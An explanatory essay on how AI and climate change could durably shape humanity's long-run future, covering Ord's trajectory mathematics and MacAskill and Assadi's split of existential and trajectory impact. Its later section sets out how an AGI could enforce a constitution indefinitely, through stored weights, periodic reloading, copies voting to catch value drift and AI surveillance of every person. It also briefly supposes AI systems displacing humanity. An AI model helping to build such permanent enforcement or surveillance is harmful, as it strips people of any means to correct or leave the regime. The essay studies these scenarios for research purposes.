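# Lasting effects of AI and climate change on humanity's long-run future, short of extinction

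## What counts as a trajectory change

Artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change could each leave humanity alive and still make its future better or worse for a very long time. Such a shift is usually called a trajectory change. The trajectory is the course of civilisation over its whole future, which writers often draw as a curve of value over time. Longtermist philosophers, who think people today should care a great deal about how the far future goes, have mostly asked how likely AI and climate change are to kill everyone or end civilisation for good.

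A government could use very advanced AI to police its citizens and run its army so well that no rebellion or coup could succeed. Before he dies, its leader could hand power to an AI system that has his aims and does not age. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a regime much like this one, and nothing in the regime's design would require it ever to end. In the case of climate change, carbon dioxide that people emit over a few centuries warms the ice sheets, and the seas keep rising for ten thousand years. Humanity survives in both examples. To count as a trajectory change, either one would have to matter for the whole future, not just for the generations who live through it.

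An effect can last thousands of years without changing humanity's trajectory. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and perhaps a billion if it lasts until Earth becomes uninhabitable. Ten thousand years of rising water would fill 5% of the shorter span and a thousandth of one percent of the longer. If people moved inland, rebuilt and carried on much as they would have anyway, the flooding would be a long and damaging episode, but the value of the future would then return to its old path. Rising seas would matter for the whole future only if they left behind some loss that later people could not or would not repair. The regime could fill the entire span, but it still might not count as a trajectory change, because the world might have drifted into a similar regime a little later without it.

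### Extinction, existential catastrophe and milder change

Extinction needs little explanation. An existential catastrophe is a wider category, and people can live through one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition most of this literature uses, includes any premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2013 he divided such catastrophes into four classes, which Goff (2025) lists:

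- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, where civilisation lasts but never gets beyond a technological level far below what is possible;
- flawed realisation, where civilisation reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably bad form;
- subsequent ruination, where a mature civilisation with good prospects later loses them.

A permanent global tyranny counts as a flawed realisation if it is bad enough. So the AI regime might be an existential catastrophe even though billions of people would be alive under it.

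Some lasting changes are milder than the destruction of a civilisation's potential. For example, a civilisation might last for millions of years with slightly better or worse moral values than it would otherwise have had. The difference could be very large when added up over all that time.

Writers disagree about how large a change must be to count as "drastic". Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the doctoral thesis that made "trajectory change" a working term, treats preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of trajectory change, which puts drastic and mild changes in the same category. Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, because he counts getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state as one. Greaves and MacAskill mainly distinguish extinction from futures in which somebody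 still exists, and they place both AI takeover and the everlasting dictator in the second group.

From here on, "trajectory change" has the narrower meaning of a very long-lasting, avoidable and morally significant change in the value of the future that does not come from causing or preventing an existential catastrophe. Only some of the cases in the following sections meet this definition. For some cases, including the tyranny, whether they meet it depends on how much value one thinks they would destroy.

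### Sticky, avoidable and significant

A trajectory change must be sticky, meaning that its effects last extremely long. Even a few thousand years, the age of the Indian caste system, is short by this standard. The change must also not be inevitable, so bringing something about a little before it would have happened anyway does not count. Finally, it must be morally significant.

Stickiness is harder to achieve than it looks because, as Beckstead concedes, if people can fix a future problem now, future people can usually fix it too. He sees two exceptions. Values may shift so that later people no longer regard it as a problem, or a standard may become so entrenched that it is no longer worth changing.

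One way to tell a trajectory change from a speed-up in development is to ask whether the same thing would have happened later anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have, so Beckstead credits him with speeding up development. By contrast, the particular group of men who wrote the American Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it became hard to alter once it existed. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early typewriters and survived because so many people had learned to type on it. Beckstead has in mind effects that last much longer.

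William MacAskill set a similar standard twelve years later in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. He asks for effects that are path-dependent and extremely persistent, and that predictably influence the expected value of the future, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. He counts effects as extremely persistent, roughly, if their expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's.

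Path dependence is the same test as inevitability, and persistence is a measurable form of stickiness. The remaining pair, moral significance and predictability, do not match. Beckstead counts the death of Jesus as a trajectory change, but he also says that no one could have predicted how far the effects of Jesus's life would reach. An event like that can be enormously significant in hindsight and still fail MacAskill's predictability condition, because nobody at the time could have said whether it would make the distant future better or worse. Significance is enough for a historian asking what has changed the course of civilisation, but someone deciding what to do now also needs predictability, because they can't aim at an effect whose direction is unknown.

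### Washing out, and states that persist

The standard objection to the idea of a trajectory change is that the effects of actions "wash out", or fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill's precise version compares two actions by the expected difference they make to the value of the world at each later moment. If that difference shrinks fast enough over time, near-term effects dominate and the far future has no bearing on the decision.

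This claim is about expected effects. Actual effects often never fade. For example, a chance meeting can change which children are born, and so who all their descendants are. But a person choosing today has no idea whether those descendants will make the world better or worse, so the expected difference falls to roughly zero. Greaves and MacAskill accept that many decisions are like this, but deny that all of them are.

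Their counterexample is an abstract structure. Picture every detailed condition that the world could be in at a single moment, and picture history as a path through that space of conditions. A persistent state is a region of the space such that, once the path enters it, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. Now suppose that:

1. there are at least two persistent states, and they differ a good deal in value;
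2. the world is in neither of them yet, but could settle into one or the other in the foreseeable future;
3. something people can do now changes the probability of ending up in the better one.

The effects of such an action do not fade quickly, because the definition requires persistence. The world may eventually leave the region, as long as the expected time until it does is long. It can also change any amount while it remains inside.

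Extinction is the clearest example of a trajectory change. Human non-existence is persistent, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that human existence is too, so tiny changes in the probability of extinction can matter a great deal. On their most cautious estimate, a hundred trillion lives are still to come, and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. An eternal regime has the same structure, except that humanity survives. A world under one ruling AI and a world under another could both last as long as civilisation does and differ greatly in how good they are.

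Many people who press the objection make an exception for extinction, and conclude that preventing it is the only reliable way to affect the far future. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who occupies the region, and might be worth, for example, 75% less than a simple calculation suggests. (Greaves and MacAskill had called the chance of *humanity* re-evolving minuscule, which is a different question.) These probabilities are guesses, and a sceptic can accept them all and still favour preventing extinction, while valuing it less.

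The same sceptic has more trouble with AI takeover. If AI systems displaced humanity, their civilisation would probably last and grow, so anyone who thinks takeover would be bad for the long run must judge one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. The washing-out objection was supposed to rule out such judgements. The sceptic could reply that human and AI civilisations differ far more than two human ones do, and MacAskill accepts that they might. But that is a difference of degree, so some human-run futures could still be predictably better than others.

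### Lock-in

People who write about AI and the long run often say that a regime or a set of values might get "locked in". MacAskill considers three meanings for the phrase. The most natural, a state that society cannot leave, excludes the case of a dictator who could change his mind at any time but never does. Forethought's essay treats such cases as central.

A second option is to call a state locked in if it will very probably persist. This definition depends on how much a state can change and still count as the same one. A society in an endless cycle of boom and bust keeps changing, yet seems locked in. Or suppose that either the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain). The winner's system of government might become unrecognizable over the following centuries, but which country won could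 still affect how well the future goes. A definition that requires an unchanging state would exclude this effect.

MacAskill thinks the best definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can do.) They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time, and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Similarly, values are locked in worldwide if powerful actors might come to hold many different values before the event, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in doesn't require anything to stop changing, and the remaining possibilities may be good.

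This definition handles the hard cases, but it sets no sharp boundary for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Lock-in then becomes a large amount of predictable path dependence, which differs from smaller amounts only in degree. MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence" and to treat lock-in as its strong form. Another reason to prefer this term is that uncertainty can fall because people discover something that was already settled, which changes no trajectory. Path dependence excludes such cases because it requires that history could easily have gone another way.

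### From astronomical waste to the present debate

The debate began with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the stars. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star across the Virgo Supercluster, Bostrom put the loss at over ten trillion lives per second. He concluded that whether humanity ever settles the stars matters far more than whether faster technological progress gets it there sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. On his figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He therefore argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their chief goal.

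His argument compares safety with speed but leaves out how good the future is if it happens, which Beckstead took into account. Beckstead argued that an existential risk of x% matters so much because it takes x% off the expected value of the future, and that anything else that makes the whole future better or worse by some fraction matters in the same way. He suggested that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might have a small permanent effect on social norms and political systems, and he considered even an expected improvement of one millionth large enough to matter.

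Beckstead did not claim that pursuing such changes was better than reducing existential risk. He thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it works even for people who know very little about what that future will be like. He doubted that anyone could say in advance which small changes would last, so he recommended broad measures such as better education, science and politics. He also said he was not very confident in his thesis as a whole.

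Interest revived in 2025 and 2026 largely because of AI. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had come to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities with rapid technological change soon after. If he is right, there are now specific events to worry about, whereas Beckstead could suggest only general improvement. The Forethought essay lists several, including institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, roughly how widely its possible values spread, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is his own judgement and depends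 heavily on AGI arriving this century.

Climate change is not on his list. He expects advanced technology to let people predict and manage almost any environmental risk, so anyone arguing that climate change will do lasting harm has to identify damage that technology would not repair.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi use this argument to oppose Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Their summary, *Against Maxipok* (Forethought), bases the case on lock-in, the possibility that values, institutions and the distribution of power all become fixed in the coming century. People could influence what gets fixed, when, and whether it happens at all.

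## How a trajectory change is measured against a risk of extinction

Comparing a slightly better future with a slightly safer one requires a common unit. Beckstead suggested treating both as percentages of the future's expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord develops this idea mathematically in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism*.

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis in years, starting from today, and the height of the curve, v(t), is the value of humanity at time t. For a classical utilitarian that height would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The curve stops at τ (the Greek letter tau), when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from now until τ. It equals the average height, v̄, multiplied by the duration:

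V = v̄ τ

An action that changes the future produces a different curve. The action's value is the area between the old curve and the new one, counted as positive where the new curve is higher and negative where it is lower.

The area is height times width, so the future could be worth far more than the present century because it has many more centuries, because the average one is much better, or both. If humanity has 10,000 centuries left, about the lifespan of a typical species, and the average one is ten times as good as this one, the whole future is worth 100,000 times as much as the present century. Ord thinks either factor could be a billion or more.

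### Assumptions behind the curve

These sums make sense only if people can at least roughly add up value. Value must also be separable over time, which means that each bit of it belongs to a particular time and the total is the sum across times.

Many moral views fit Ord's curve, including the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and a view that adds up the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time. But a view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not fit, because what a person born in the year 3000 adds to that average depends on how well people lived in the year 1000. Ord also has to exclude views on which an extra person counts for less the more people have ever lived. Personal freedoms and unbreakable rules don't appear in the curve if they matter for reasons other than value. Someone who thinks an everlasting tyranny wrongs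 its subjects regardless of the total value will have to weigh that wrong separately.

Ord does not discount the future. Economists usually count a dollar in fifty years as worth less than a dollar today, partly because later people will probably be richer and get less out of it. That is a good reason to discount money, but it doesn't apply to v(t), which measures value directly. Some economists also discount value itself, just because it comes later. Ord points out in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that at a rate of 1% a year, damage that starts in 500 years and continues for a billion years counts for less than a single year of the same damage today. At that rate, a change that lasts a thousand years hardly differs in value from one that lasts as long as civilisation. Without discounting, though, a future that never ended could have infinite value, so Ord considers only futures of finite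 length.

### Four simple changes

To work out the area between two curves, one would normally need to know their shapes, and nobody knows the shape of humanity's future. Ord gets round this problem by picking four idealised changes whose value depends on only a few features of the curve:

- An advancement shifts the curve earlier, so that humanity reaches every later stage, say, a year sooner.
- A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, and so on.
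- A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment.
- An enhancement multiplies the height of the curve by the same factor at every moment.

In the formulas below, v(0) is the value of humanity now and v(τ) is its value at the end. δ is a small amount and γ is a factor, so a 1% improvement has γ = 1.01. The value of an advancement or speed-up depends on whether humanity still ends at the same time or ends earlier, along with everything else.

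| Change | New curve | Value added | Grows with duration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end stays put | v(t + δt) | ≈ (v(τ) − v(0)) δt | No |
| Advancement, end moves forward | v(t + δt) | ≈ −v(0) δt | No |
| Speed-up, end stays put | v(γt) | ≈ (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/γ) τ | Yes |
| Speed-up, end moves forward | v(γt) | −v̄ (1 − 1/γ) τ | Yes |
| Gain | v(t) + δv | δv τ | Yes |
| Enhancement | γ v(t) | (γ − 1) v̄ τ | Yes |

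If the future is ten times as long, with the same average and final values, a gain or an enhancement is worth ten times as much, but an advancement is worth the same. Unlike gains, enhancements also become more valuable as the average moment gets better. Someone who expects a very long and very good future should therefore care much more about enhancements than about gains or advancements.

Beckstead and Ord use "speed-up" differently. Edison sped up development in Beckstead's sense, but in Ord's terms the light bulb was at most an advancement, because it arrived earlier without permanently changing the pace of later progress. Speed-ups in Ord's sense are hard to find. Agriculture greatly increased the pace of progress, but it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it first probably only brought it forward. Ord suggests the phonetic alphabet as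 a better candidate, since it appeared only once.

Gains are also uncommon, because most improvements to people's lives are worth more when there are more people to enjoy them. The clearest examples are saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art, if its value is proportional to how long it survives. Permanently destroying a species would be a loss, the opposite of a gain.

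Better moral values could be an enhancement if they led people to produce better outcomes at every later time. But people might have reached those values eventually anyway, in which case the improvement would be temporary. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, and thinks those that come before some kind of lock-in are the most likely to meet it. The opposite of an enhancement is a diminution, such as an everlasting regime that made every moment 30% worse.

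### Progress that brings the end forward

The value of a permanent one-year lead depends on how good life is now and at the end of humanity's future, not directly on how long that future lasts. Suppose humanity gets a year ahead in science, technology, wealth, social norms and everything else. It skips the coming year at today's level and reaches every later stage a year early. If something external sets the end date, such as the sun burning out, this leaves an extra year at the end, which people spend at whatever level they have reached by then. The years in between are the same, only earlier, so the benefit is the value of that final year minus the value of the present year, or (v(τ) − v(0)) δt with δt equal to one year. If life at the end is no better than life now, the advancement is worthless.

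Now suppose that humanity ends because somebody discovers a technology that inevitably kills everyone soon afterwards. Advancing progress by a year also brings that discovery forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's level and gains no year at the end to replace it. This does harm as long as life today is worth living. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

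Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions would happen at the same time whatever humanity did. Nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence might all come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord complains that historians can show in great detail that progress has improved people's lives without having any evidence about whether it also shortens humanity's future. He does not try to say which kind of ending is more likely, or conclude that progress is bad.

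One reply is that an advancement could gain much more than it could lose. If a final year would be ten times as good as a present one, an advancement of a year gains nine present years' worth of value if the end date stays fixed, and loses only one if the end date comes a year sooner too. A 10% chance of a fixed end date is then enough to break even. Ord finds this reply promising, but it only works if the last years are good, and a civilisation that survives until its stars burn out might decline for a long time first. In that case, an advancement that wore off at the peak would be better than a permanent one, because people would reach the peak sooner without reaching the decline sooner. Bostrom's argument about delays in settling the stars concerned roughly this kind of temporary advancement.

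Another reply is that an advancement might avoid some danger by skipping a year. Suppose that each year spent at the present stage carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, and that getting a year ahead removes one year of that risk. The expected value of everything afterwards then rises by about 0.1%. This gain outweighs the loss of the year if the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. But the gain comes from increased safety, so the argument is now about reducing existential risk.

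### Survival as a multiplier

Ord uses a deliberately simple model of existential risk, in which the catastrophe happens almost immediately or not at all, and the future is worth nothing if it happens. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a project raises it to 81%. The expected value of the future is then multiplied by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. A permanent improvement that made every moment 1.25% better would do the same amount of good. In both cases the gain is (γ − 1) v̄ τ, where γ is the factor by which the chance of survival or the quality of the future increases.

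v̄ and τ appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel. People who disagree about whether humanity has a million years left or a billion can still agree on whether a given enhancement is better than a given reduction in risk.

Advancements compare much less favourably. If humanity would otherwise spend a million years on a high plateau of value, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the increase in the chance of survival is much easier to achieve, because moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive for a year. The comparison would be closer if value grew exponentially until the end, because shifting an exponential curve to the left raises every point on it by the same proportion, as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially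 for very long, because even the resources of a civilisation spreading through space in every direction would grow only with the cube of time.

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord shows that the discount rate can cancel as well. He got the idea from a paper by the economist Charles Jones about the economic gains and extinction risks of advanced AI. Ord considers a technology that either kills everyone at once or multiplies the quality of all future life by some factor k. Developing it has a higher expected value than never having it if the chance of survival is above 1/k. The size of the future population and the risk of later extinction also cancel, as long as the gamble doesn't change them.

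By this result, if a technology would make life ten times better, the break-even chance of survival is only 10%, so developing it would be worth any risk of extinction up to 90%. Ord calls this disconcerting, but answers that people concerned about AI mostly don't propose giving it up for ever. They want to develop it more slowly and carefully, which might bring the same benefits at much lower risk. How many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth does depend on the discount rate, so the agreement doesn't extend to this choice, which people are more likely to face.

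The discount rate also affects the comparison if an improvement fades. Discounting reduces the value of a benefit that disappears within a few centuries much less than it reduces the value of humanity's survival, because most of that value lies further in the future.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many decisions affect both the chance of catastrophe and the quality of the future if there isn't one. MacAskill and Assadi's Forethought paper separates the two effects. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money:

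EVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- EVx is how much expected value the action adds compared with the baseline.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person takes the action and no existential catastrophe occurs, and Kb is the same quantity under the baseline.

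If the future is worth nothing after an existential catastrophe, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has an expected value of PbKb. The difference is PxKx − PbKb, and adding and subtracting PxKb splits it into the two terms above. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact, the part of the difference that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe. They call Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs.

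Scoring an existential catastrophe as zero is a good approximation only if almost none of the future's value would remain. Forethought's summary describes existential catastrophes as leaving the future roughly as bad as extinction would. Ord thinks that at most about a tenth of the original value could remain, in which case the zero overstates the benefit of prevention only slightly. Preventing a tyranny that preserved 40% of the future's value would save 60 points out of 100, but someone who classed it as an existential catastrophe and scored it as zero would credit prevention with all 100. Such a regime belongs in K, the value of surviving futures. The formula also goes wrong for futures that are much worse than extinction, because making one of them less bad adds nothing to either term.

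### The world government

Forethought's paper gives a hypothetical example of an action that lowers the risk of extinction but makes the future worse if humanity survives. In the example, small terrorist groups can use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. Countries could respond by forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

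Suppose Kb is 100, so that one point is 1% of the value of a surviving future, and there are no other risks. The chance of survival is 0.99 without the world government and 1 with it, but the world government lowers the value of a surviving future from 100 to 95.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- Total: −4

The world government guarantees a future with a value of 95. Going without it gives a 99% chance of a future with a value of 100, for an expected value of 99. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because it gives the higher chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

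MacAskill and Assadi made up these numbers for illustration, and fairly modest changes reverse the result. If the risk of extinction were 6%, the world government would be the better option by one point. It would also be slightly better if the 1% risk returned every century and the government removed it for six centuries, because the chance of surviving that long without the government would be only about 94%. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, would doubt that a lasting loss of 5% is realistic.

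### The chance of lasting

The example also assumes that the damage lasts forever. Ord represents fading effects with a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls as the effect wears off. A cruder option is to keep the effect at full strength until some date and then remove it. Ord suggests calling a change lasting if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future.

If rising seas made life 2% worse for 10,000 years, and humanity would otherwise have had a constant quality of life for 200,000 years, the loss would be 0.1% of the total value of that future. Lowering humanity's chance of survival by one part in a thousand would cause the same expected loss.

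For rough comparisons, it is enough to multiply the trajectory impact by the probability that the change lasts, and to treat a change that doesn't last as having no long-run effect. If the world government's authoritarian control has only a 10% chance of lasting, the expected trajectory impact shrinks from −5 to −0.5, and the total changes from negative to +0.5. The government is worth having if that chance is below 20%, provided it still prevents the attack.

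The same adjustment applies to improvements. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that a reform would make surviving futures 2% better without affecting that chance. With Kb at 100 again, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reform that is certain to last | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |
| Reform with a 10% chance of lasting | 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 | 0.18 |
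| Cutting catastrophe risk by one percentage point | 0.01 × 100 | 1.0 |

If the reform is certain to last, it is worth nearly twice as much as the reduction in risk. If it has a 10% chance of lasting, it is worth less than a fifth as much. The two are worth the same when the reform has about a 56% chance of lasting.

The relevant probability is the chance that the reform lasts and that nobody would have made it later anyway.

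The comparison also depends on how much the money needed for the reform could reduce the risk of catastrophe instead. If it could cut that risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth 0.1, and the reform would be the better choice even with a 10% chance of lasting.

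## A constitution enforced by AI systems

No law or regime has ever had much chance of lasting for a large share of humanity's future. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire had stood for about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Advanced AI might greatly improve those odds, because a government could entrust its constitution to AI systems that don't age, keep to their original purpose and are strong enough to put down any opposition. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case that this could work.

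### Why earlier rulers failed

Past rulers died, and they could not decide what the next generation would value. They also had to govern through officials and soldiers with their own aims, so they could not build institutions that would reliably carry on their work.

Ageing may limit dictators' time in power less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would keep power for only four more years without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons before they would die of old age.

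Regimes can fall when foreigners invade or the army changes sides. New technology can also undermine the values that a regime depends on. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. A ruler who wanted to permanently determine the future would have had to prevent all of this.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel is spinning, but the ball always settles in one slot. Similarly, history could become stable after a turbulent past. Whether that will happen soon depends on what AGI would let a government do.

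### The four steps

Suppose that a single power dominates the world after the arrival of AGI. It might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, and how it got there is a separate question. It wants a particular constitution to stay in force indefinitely. MacAskill, restating the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, says that it could do the following:

1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
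2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, the government could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many different places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time, and have it check whether the versions now in charge still hold the original goal.

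A written constitution has no equivalent of the fourth step. American judges have to work out what James Madison and Alexander Hamilton would have thought about cases neither man imagined. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up their ghosts and asking them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about the Bible, whose authors still influence the world although nobody can ask them about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a particular person's brain, or a newly designed AGI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length.

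### Exact copies and changing goals

Computers store information as discrete digits, so they can detect and repair errors. Suppose that each stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping during some period, independently of the others. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. The computer can then correct any copy that disagrees with the majority before the next period begins. More efficient codes provide the same protection with much less duplication.

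Computation can be protected in the same way. Several machines carry out each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so even an extremely long calculation remains feasible. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that errors would be extremely unlikely to alter the stored values, even over billions of years.

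The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every digit there at once, which is why the copies have to be far apart.

Exact copying preserves the AGI as it was when its makers stored it. The versions that run the country have to learn new facts and skills, and learning might change their values even without a hardware error. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, not as a separate list that stays the same as they learn. If AGI is similar, Finnveden and colleagues think it would be hard to be confident that experience would never shift its goals.

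They therefore describe an institution that could stay on course even if some of its members drifted. It would often reset the systems that do routine work to a well-tested state. Systems with less experience, and so less opportunity to drift, would supervise those that need long experience. For an important decision, the institution would run several copies of the original AGI, describe the situation differently to each, and let them discuss the answer. If a few systems had drifted at random, the others would outvote them.

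Voting among copies does not correct a flaw that they all share. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution, a thousand perfect copies would misunderstand it in the same way and agree with each other. The later steps can only preserve the goal that the first step produced.

### How long it could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if these threatened its values. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and give this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. Such a society would have to leave Earth, since the sun will probably kill all complex life here within one or two billion years.

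Natural disasters probably could not end the institution early. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and ruining harvests for several years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. The main remaining threats are the exhaustion of usable energy, a physical event that affects the whole universe, and a stronger alien civilisation, which the institution might not meet for billions of years. The institution would also stop if its own constitution required it to.

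Human opponents would have little leverage because loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike or mutiny would change nothing. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. It could assign an AI system to watch each person if necessary. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, so the argument depends on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer, and they expect AGI to do both. They are less sure about hacking, which could do more damage in a world with more centralised power.

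The institution would not have to be this secure from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, and uses those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. But a government with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have only a 42% chance of surviving all 17. To be likely to last that long, it would have to become more secure over time, as well as plan further ahead.

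All of this concerns feasibility. *AGI and Lock-in* contains much less discussion of whether anyone would want to build such an institution, although it mentions that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence.

### Living rulers and designed successors

Even without a constitution, values could outlast a generation if the people who held them did not die. The Forethought essay gives the hypothetical example of Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer or training an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Sandberg's estimate of four extra years would be a poor guide to this regime, because Stalin would have faced neither old age nor disloyal subordinates.

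The copies might not be loyal to each other, though. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human goals are about oneself, so each copy of a person would want its own happiness and could conflict with the others. A government of Stalin copies, for example, might be unusually prone to purges. The risk of such conflict is one reason to expect a newly designed AGI to give its makers more control than a copied human would.

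Rulers would have less need to live forever if they could choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers, and he thinks people will probably become able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him, and would need little force to stay in power.

Designing successors could also do lasting damage in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses because older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them, not because the older ones change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, parents and AI developers could unintentionally stop it by passing on the moral views of their own time.

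People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind, and a party member might make her loyalty irrevocable to prove it. Some of these changes would leave people with no reason to reverse them. For example, someone could choose to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to. A few such people would have little effect on the long run unless they also held power for an extremely long time, which is the case that worries MacAskill.

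### Cases the founders did not foresee

Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and a citizen later makes a thousand digital copies of herself. The text doesn't settle whether she now has one vote or a thousand and one. The original AGI could rule on this, but someone would first have to explain how the world had changed, and a different explanation might lead to a different ruling. If an AGI had learned a great deal and now disagreed with its earlier self, it would also be hard to tell whether its values had drifted or it understood the question better.

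Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest some signs that the newer version has drifted. It might break a rule so clear that any sensible listener would object. A less-informed copy might hear a fair summary of the newer version's reasoning and be confident that the newer version had abandoned something essential. Or the ruling might depend on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. Finnveden et al. accept that checking for these signs may leave some arbitrariness.

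If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option that was not the best, and avoid the question from then on. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or technological change so that new questions rarely arose, which would make a fixed text much easier to apply. But halting technology far below what is possible would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, so that version of the constitution would not be a trajectory change in the narrow sense.

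If careful reflection leads everyone to much the same conclusions wherever they start, an institution that allowed philosophy might last, but its founders' choice of values would make little difference in the end. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that its claim about preserving many different values would then be false for any institution willing to reflect.

### Rival powers and treaties
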